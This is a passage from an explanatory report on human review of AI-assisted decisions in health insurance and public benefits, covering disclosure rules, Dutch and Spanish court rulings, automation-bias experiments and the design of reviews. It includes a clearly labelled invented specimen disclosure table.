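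An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it. People affected by its decisions should be able to get a timely human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

These duties are stronger than Britain's, but much of the evidence stays inside the agency. The public can learn from an inventory entry that a system exists and roughly what it does, but the memorandum does not require the agency to publish the full impact assessment. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, not the state offices that decide SNAP and Medicaid claims or private insurers making their own coverage decisions.

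### What insurers disclose

Insurers voluntarily disclose little about their use of AI. According to the state insurance commissioners' survey that Mello and colleagues cite, less than a quarter tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. An insurer with such a process could still decide never to tell them. Practice may have changed since the survey.

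Some insurers know too little about their own models to disclose much. Mello and colleagues report that a significant share don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, and that one large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools. They want regulators to require insurers to report which tools they used, how they used them and what the results were. Without such a requirement, outsiders depend on lawsuits and luck to get this information. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public learned how often clinicians disagreed with the AI in WISeR, a Medicare pilot of prior authorization, only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records.

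### Two arguments for secrecy, and two court rulings

Agencies and vendors usually justify withholding information about a system by arguing either that the information is commercially valuable or that dishonest people would use it to avoid detection. Courts in the Netherlands and Spain have examined both arguments.

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for benefit, tax and employment fraud. Municipalities and agencies pooled their records on the residents of a chosen neighborhood, covering up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A separate organization replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Analysts at the ministry then examined the matches and reported the people they considered worth investigating.

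The government kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret because it expected people who knew them to adapt their behavior. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque to justify the intrusion. They could not verify the government's description of how SyRI worked. The law also didn't require anyone to tell residents that the system had analyzed their data, so people might never learn that they were the subject of a risk report. Because the government had used SyRI in disadvantaged neighborhoods, the court also saw a risk of discrimination, which outsiders had no way to test for.

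The court struck down the legislation without ordering the government to publish the model. An agency can therefore still argue for keeping some indicators secret. But it has to give an independent reviewer enough information to check the system, and it cannot expect judges to accept its claims without verification.

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for government transparency, found that BOSCO was rejecting some eligible applicants, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk that attackers would find weaknesses in the program. Two lower courts upheld the refusal, but in September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

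The Court gave less weight to intellectual property because the state owned BOSCO and was not selling it. It also took into account that the program carries out a law. People who can read the law but not the code cannot check that the two match. The Court reasoned that openness can also make software more secure against attackers, since outsiders may report flaws that the owner would otherwise miss.

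A private vendor has a better claim to confidentiality than the Spanish state did, because a competitor could copy its code. But that claim doesn't cover most of what the public needs, since a competitor couldn't rebuild the product from its error rate or from how often reviewers change its recommendations. When a dispute depends on protected material, a judge can review it in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice required in the Austrian credit case, or let the affected person use it under a confidentiality order, as the judge in Idaho proposed.

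Whether disclosure helps fraudsters depends on what the system measures. BOSCO checks legal conditions such as income. A household whose income really falls below the limit is entitled to the discount, so publishing the limit does no harm. A fraud indicator, however, is only indirect evidence. If an agency treats low water use as a sign that a claimant lives elsewhere and publishes this, a dishonest claimant can leave a tap running. The agency has good reason to keep that indicator and its threshold from the public, but not from an auditor. It could still publish the types of data it uses and the false positive rate for each group.

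Source code is also more useful for some systems than for others. BOSCO's code contains the rules that decide each application, so a programmer can check it for missing rules. A predictive model's code may show little more than how the model learns from data. To judge the model, an outsider needs either test results or access to the trained model and suitable cases to run through it.

### A specimen disclosure record

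The Medicaid plan in the therapy example could publish the record below for its summarizing software. The system and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Therapy request assistant, version 3.2. An outside vendor supplies it. The plan's medical director is responsible for its use. |
| Purpose | It summarizes medical records and recommends how many physical therapy sessions to cover after joint surgery. It may approve a request in full. It may not reduce or deny one. We do not use it for children. |
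| Inputs | The request form, 12 months of medical notes and our coverage guideline. It does not receive earlier denials. Notes may mention a patient's age, sex, disability or first language. |
| Validation | Two physicians read the full records for 1,200 past requests and agreed on the right number of sessions. Version 3.1 recommended too few in 96 cases (8%). |
| Results by language of notes | English: 60 of 1,000 (6%). Other languages: 36 of 200 (18%). |
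| Results by disability before surgery | None recorded: 54 of 900 (6%). Mobility disability: 42 of 300 (14%). |
| Known failures | Summaries can omit warnings in scanned or handwritten notes. In a check of 400 records that mentioned a fall, 22 summaries left it out. |
| Role of the reviewer | A physician decides every request that the software does not approve. She has the full record, can change any recommendation and must write her own reasons. The median review takes six minutes. |
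| Use, January to June 2026 | 12,000 requests. The software approved 9,000 and referred 3,000 with a recommendation to cover fewer sessions or none. |
| Override rate | Physicians changed 450 of the 3,000 referred recommendations (15%). They approved 360 of these requests in full and changed the number of sessions in 90. |
| Overturn rate | Patients appealed 264 of 2,640 adverse decisions (10%). We reversed 132 (50% of appeals). |
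| Last change | 14 September 2026: the vendor replaced the language model. We will repeat the validation by 31 January 2027. |

The plan has to give the numbers behind each percentage. If it divided the 450 changes by all 12,000 requests, it would report an override rate of less than 4%, although physicians never saw 9,000 of those requests. The overall error rate of 8% would also be misleading on its own, because the rate is three times as high for patients whose notes are not in English as for other patients. A regulator could ask why the plan doesn't send requests with non-English notes straight to a physician, with the full record and no summary.

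A hospital's lawyer might notice the last row first. The plan tested version 3.1 and now uses version 3.2, so it has no evidence of how accurate the software is for any decision after 14 September.

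## What experiments show about people who check automated advice

An override rate doesn't show how many wrong recommendations reviewers accepted unless someone has checked which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give people cases with known answers and decide in advance when the advice will be wrong.

A reviewer can fail by following wrong advice, by rejecting right advice, or by doing either more often for some groups than for others. Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. A physician who distrusts every recommendation will catch more of the software's mistakes but also reject more of its correct advice.

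### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to make the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

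| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, so part of the drop reflects the loss of that help. The product was fictitious, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. A real tool should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

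Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the software. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

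Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may make their mistakes more persuasive than mistakes in a bare rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

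Those scores average all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether unreliable advice is worse than none.

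Experiments on AI advice need a comparison with unaided doctors because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they saw its advice, and in 40.4% when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, the unaided figure suggests that most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice, perhaps because the cases were hard for both doctors and the AI. So when caseworkers agree with a wrong fraud score, their agency can't assume that the score persuaded them.

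*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined real consultations at 16 clinics in Kenya, where staff could click a button to get GPT-4o's advice on a patient's notes. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of these consultations judged the advice potentially harmful in 115, and concluded that staff had fully or partly adopted it in 67 (58%). Staff acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Follow-up found no patient who had been injured by the potentially harmful advice.

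Those two percentages are less clear evidence that staff preferred bad advice than they seem. When the researchers audited the responses flagged as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept to her own plan could therefore count as having adopted harmful advice, while following good advice usually required her to change something.

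### Rejecting right advice

In 362 of the Kenyan consultations, the model gave helpful guidance and the clinician still went ahead with a potentially harmful plan. In a parallel study, staff said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit local conditions, such as when it sometimes suggested tests that the clinics didn't offer. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

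*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, included an expert review of 1,000 red alerts, which the software issued when it classified something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. The experts rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 encounters. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, clinicians had followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of those 716 encounters, which a count of rejected alerts would miss.

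Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system without openly rejecting it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement over conventional resources, although the model scored higher when it worked alone. The doctors may have dismissed good answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

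### Relying on advice more for some groups than for others

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. In the first of their three experiments in the Netherlands, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than they followed the same prediction from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated this result and also found selective adherence, whether the advice came from software or an expert.

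The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not find selective adherence. In the scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the bias could return as memories fade. Officials may instead be less prone to it than the public. The experiments also don't show that officials are good at resisting wrong advice, because they compared two sources of advice and people may trust both too much.

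*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants grew after judges began using risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low or moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. The same score can thus lead to different outcomes, which an audit of the software alone wouldn't detect.

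*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* tested the same concern in medicine. Fifty American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by a white man for some and a Black woman for others, and then received AI advice. The doctors' accuracy rose by similar amounts for both patients. This is reassuring, but a study with 50 doctors and a single case could easily miss a modest difference.

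Automated advice can also narrow the gap in people's accuracy between light and dark skin. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public tried to distinguish skin cancer from harmless moles, and their accuracy differed by about 3.3 percentage points between the two. The difference fell to 1.7 points when they had help from a model that the researchers had trained to perform about equally on both.

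### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners on its child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, for the chance that a child would later be reported again or placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or higher, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

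A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts such as a family's past contact with child services. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, because after investigation the county opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. For cases that should have received the highest scores, the rate of investigation hardly depended on the displayed score.

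Screeners were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software displayed as requiring investigation and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake, so they noticed some of the errors but still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates. Overestimates are the more relevant error for a benefits agency because they put eligible claimants under suspicion.

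The screeners did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the highest scores. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the highest-scoring cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that screeners followed the tool differently depending on a child's race or the poverty of the neighborhood.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the screeners' success to several features of the job. Screeners had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, they heard the original call, and they could open the county's records, which showed the correct history when the tool had used a zero to calculate the score. But errors were unusually easy to detect in this setting because screeners could check the software's wrong facts against the right ones. If the model had instead given too much weight to correct facts, the records would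 not have contradicted the score.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI.

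The result depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are poor at a task are probably also poor at judging when the AI is wrong.

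A short calculation shows why accurate software is hard to improve on. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right ones that she changes to something wrong. Then:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than she makes right ones wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but changes 45 of the 900 right ones to wrong ones leaves five more errors than she found. To break even here, she must be nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to make a right one wrong. If the software is right 98% of the time, she must be 49 times as likely.

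This calculation gives every error the same weight, although a wrong denial usually does more harm than a wrong approval. Reviewing proposed denials can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers the overall percentage of correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results cover only the measures researchers chose to study, so the results exclude benefits such as having someone who can be held responsible.

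Later evidence is broadly similar. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, or whichever of the two did better alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and compared clinicians with and without AI. With AI, they detected 79% of cancers instead of 66% and correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients instead of 82%, although the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures support giving clinicians AI, but they don't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI's own answers.

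### Whether explanations help reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An average across many tasks could hide cases where explanations help and others where they mislead, so individual experiments are still informative.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would alert clinicians to a biased model. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 received explanations and 231 did not. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models that were systematically wrong, such as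 one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray, which can reveal a bias by highlighting something irrelevant to the disease.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference between those two drops could be due to chance, so the heat maps gave clinicians little protection against a biased model.

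Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed the research and rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced that answer. The last increase was not statistically significant.

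Written explanations had stronger effects, both good and bad, in the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues. In the experiment, 623 members of the public each judged 12 images with AI advice, which was right for ten of them. When participants saw only the answer and the model's confidence, right advice raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When a language model also explained the answer, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. The language model more often described an ambiguous feature as if it clearly fitted the diagnosis than invented a symptom, which it rarely did.

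Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong, while medical students deferred to the advice more. Columbia DBMI attributes this to the doctors' ability to check an explanation against what they already know. That is plausible, but without AI the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy much. A benefits caseworker reading a model's account of a medical report may be more like the members of the public than the doctors.

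The format of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a single answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The other two formats made no significant difference.

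When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists shown a ranked list gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those shown a single answer and 30% for those shown step-by-step reasoning. Ranked lists are meant to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. The model's top answer was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than with a list (65%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from more accurate answers rather than from reasoning that radiologists could check.

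### Loss of skill

A reviewer who catches errors today may become worse at it if she rarely handles a case without software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the software. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

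A six-point fall in a cancer check is worrying, but the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to use or avoid AI, and the patients or workload may have changed between the two periods.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance to test whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations, respectively, and the seven less experienced ones in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last after adjustment for differences between patients.

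The Norwegian results make a large loss of skill less likely, but they don't rule out a modest one. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, which could have hidden a decline, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better without it, although the study included only six people.

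None of these studies covers reading claims or benefit files, where the skill is finding the relevant facts in a long record. Software that summarizes the record takes over that work entirely, whereas an endoscopist with AI still looks at the whole screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a related question about Allegheny County, where the screeners who caught wrong scores had learned the job before the tool was introduced. Nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well.

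### From short test cases to a claims queue

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases. The descriptions in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues averaged 55 words, plus images, while the physician in the therapy example has 200 pages. A participant in a vignette study has the relevant facts in front of her, so the experiment can't test whether she would open the record and find a warning that a summary had left out.

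Working conditions in experiments also differ from those in a claims department. Participants know that someone is studying them, which may make them more careful, but no patient will suffer if they are careless. They have no quota of files to finish and no manager who notices how often they disagree with the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automated advice, so reviewers in a busy claims department could do worse than the experiments suggest. None of the experiments described here tested insurers' own reviewers on coverage decisions.

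Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be in a working system. The advice was wrong in three of six cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and in two of 12 in the public skin cancer test. Frequent errors can make participants suspicious. Someone who sees one bad recommendation in 100 has little reason to expect the next, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare.

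Many of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, so their figures for how often the advice was wrong are out of date. How people respond to wrong advice depends less on the particular model, especially where researchers planted the errors. However, a better model may make mistakes that are harder to notice than the planted ones.

### Conditions that helped people catch errors

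Forming an opinion before seeing the advice seems to help when the advice is wrong. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose each image before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer from the start. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its answer first. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, the order made no significant difference. Doctors scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. These are averages over all cases, so good advice could have outweighed any harm from seeing bad advice first.

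Warnings can help too. In a later trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

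The trial tested all these signals together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light also gave the doctors new information about which answers were wrong. They may have examined the flagged cases more carefully, or they may have trusted a second set of models over the first. If they did the latter, they would still miss an error that all the models shared. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings alone also reduced the influence of a biased system, but in an invented task with fictitious diseases.

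Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work, giving software only the parts it clearly does better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this with a division fixed in advance. On average, the combination beat both the person alone and the software alone by 0.22, but with so few results the advantage could be due to chance.

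## Designing a review that can change the outcome

An insurer or agency has to decide which cases a person will review, and then give that reviewer what she needs to disagree with the software.

### Where to place the person

The most cautious design lets software approve a request or pass it to a reviewer, but never propose a denial. Patients with simple cases get an answer in seconds, and a reviewer considers the remaining cases without seeing a recommendation. The insurer or agency pays for any wrong approvals and can look for them later by checking a sample of approved requests.

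Denials can still rise under this design. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare, the largest private Medicare insurer, tested a model that approved some requests and set the others aside for staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which draws on internal company documents, reports that reviews became faster and the share of adverse decisions rose. The explanation recorded in a company committee's minutes was that earlier reviewers had missed evidence against the requests. That may be right, but a fair test would also have included a search for missed evidence in the patients' favor. The insurer also decides how readily the software approves requests. CVS, another large Medicare insurer, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests the company thought should be denied.

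A looser design lets software propose a denial that a person must confirm. Everyone facing a denial therefore gets a human reviewer, as laws such as Arizona's require. But a reviewer with a long queue can confirm each denial without reading the file.

Reviewing a sample takes much less staff time than reviewing every case, and it can be more thorough. A caseworker who spends an hour on each of 50 files may notice that the software misreads one employer's wage reports, which she would miss if she spent a minute on each of 3,000. But people outside the sample get no review. If a health plan reviews one denial in 20, the other 19 patients receive automated decisions, which California prohibits when the question is medical necessity. Sampling works better for checking approvals or for double-checking reviewers' work.

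The last option is to automate the whole decision and offer a review afterwards. British law now generally allows this for decisions that don't use sensitive data. It is the fastest design, and it has the advantage that the reviewer hears from the person affected. But she hears only from people who ask for a review, and few do. The others bear the harm of any mistake. An agency can limit that harm by continuing to pay until the review is over, as *Goldberg* requires when a state stops welfare payments.

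The case for the approvals-only design is strongest for medical necessity decisions, because the evidence is scattered through clinical notes and a wrong denial can do lasting damage. In public benefits, it is reasonable to let software confirm that a claimant qualifies and to have a caseworker contact her before the agency cuts or stops her benefits. Review after the decision may be enough when the agency refuses a new claim over a single fact that the claimant can easily see and correct.

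### Authority to disagree

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

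A reviewer has authority in practice if her decision takes effect without anyone else's approval. In Allegheny County, hotline screeners needed a supervisor's permission to leave a high-scoring family alone, but not to investigate it. Such a rule may be sensible when a child could be in danger, but it makes it easier to agree with the score than to reject it. Many agencies could create the same effect by accident if they ask for written reasons only when a caseworker overrides the software. Asking for two sentences of reasons in every case would remove that difference in effort.

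A caseworker reviewing an automated decision needs choices other than yes and no, such as asking for a missing document while payments continue. Someone also has to be able to stop the system in practice. If a caseworker finds ten wrong flags that all come from one employer's data, correcting them doesn't fix the same error in her colleagues' cases. She should be able to call a named manager who can suspend every flag based on that data the same day.

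### Competence and the original file

A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to decide the case without help, and know the software well enough to recognize where it is likely to be wrong. Mello and colleagues worry that insurance claims staff often lack clinical expertise and may struggle to spot errors in AI output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is weak protection. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the doctors had just finished a course on evaluating AI and still did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

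Training can also push reviewers toward a particular answer. In late 2021 Humana, also a large Medicare insurer, gave its reviewers presentations about long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who need hospital care for weeks. The presentations stressed the high cost of these stays and included strategies for explaining denials. The Senate Subcommittee reported that Humana's denial rate for these hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. But Humana had relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and its 2022 rate (61.4%) was only slightly above its 2019 rate (57.3%), so the presentations may have had little effect. The Subcommittee's evidence did not show how far, if at all, Humana used automation to deny requests, but people can become biased toward denial without it.

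Giving a reviewer the original file can be difficult. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that insurers have no direct access to patients' medical records and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff at doctors' offices. A reviewer who reads everything the insurer holds may therefore still see only what someone else chose to include, so she needs to be able to request the missing notes or telephone the patient's doctor. A benefits caseworker likewise needs the employer's wage report, with its dates, as well as the monthly income that the software calculated from it.

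### Time

Whether reviewers have enough time is a matter of arithmetic:

reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer works)

The plaintiffs in the Cigna case alleged that doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months. If each doctor can spend 350 hours reviewing claims over two months, the same number of denials would need the following staff:

| Time per claim | Total hours | Doctors needed |
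|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than one |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | 29 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 143 |
| 30 minutes | 150,000 | 429 |

An outsider who knows how many denials and doctors there were can reverse this calculation to find the longest possible average review time. If an insurer employed ten doctors to review these claims, they could have spent an average of no more than 42 seconds on each.

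If the calculation gives an impossible number of staff, the insurer can question fewer claims. Suppose a doctor's hour costs $150, so a ten-minute review costs $25. Reviewing a $100 claim that has a one-in-five chance of being improper saves $20 on average, which is less than the review costs, so the insurer would do better to pay the claim. Automated denial makes it worthwhile to refuse such claims only because the insurer doesn't pay anyone to read them.

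Insurers can afford to review requests for expensive care thoroughly. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare received about 327,000 requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and denied about 74,000 of them, according to the Senate Subcommittee's figures. Spending half an hour on each denial would have taken 37,000 hours, the work of 18 doctors for a year at the rate used above. Doctors would also have had to read the referred requests they approved, but even if there were as many of these as denials, 36 doctors could have done all the work.

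The AI Act sets no minimum time per case. It requires overseers to have the necessary "support", which could reasonably include time, but an agency will have to work out how much time each case needs itself.

### The order of work

Experiments give some, but inconsistent, support for having reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's. A physician could read the request and the record, then enter a provisional decision and her main reason. The software would show its recommendation only after that. If the two differed, she would look up the passage that led to the difference and record whether she changed her mind.

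This takes longer, because she does the reading before she gets any help. She also still knows that the software referred the request to her, which suggests that something is wrong with the request. The plan could weaken that signal by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved. At at least one of the insurers that the Senate Subcommittee investigated, reviewers could see the input of predictive tools on the claim file.

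Mello and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests, without an AI tool first summarizing the file and recommending a denial. Mello and colleagues accept that this saves less time.

The rule would have changed how the physician in the therapy example worked, since she relied on a summary that left out the therapist's warning. She might still have missed the warning when reading 200 pages herself, because tired people skim. An insurer would have to test software and physicians on the same records to learn which misses more. The rule also wouldn't keep AI-written text out of the file, because the surgeon's office may have used a language model to write the request.

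It is also unclear whether the proposal would allow a summary that makes no recommendation, though such a summary could omit the same warning. A safer tool would list every passage relevant to each criterion, for and against coverage, with a link to the page and no conclusion. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare described one of its tools similarly, saying that it pointed clinicians to the main evidence and was never in itself a reason to approve or deny. In testing, the tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Patients lost nothing if clinicians had been spending that time searching for documents, but if clinicians stopped reading the pages that the tool did not point to, it influenced their decisions even without making a recommendation.

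### Incentives

A reviewer who has authority, skill, time and the full file may still follow the software if disagreeing makes her job harder. An organization can discourage disagreement by setting targets for agreement, imposing quotas that reviewers can meet only by reading quickly, or having a manager question every override.

The financial pressure behind these measures can be large. According to the Senate Subcommittee, CVS calculated in 2019 that denying requests for inpatient care had saved its Medicare Advantage business more than $660 million the year before. In 2022, CVS postponed a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings would be "too large". Paying outside vendors a share of the savings, as Medicare does in its WISeR pilot, puts the same pressure on them. Welfare agencies that face penalties for overpayments also have a reason to prefer caseworkers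 who suspend doubtful claims.

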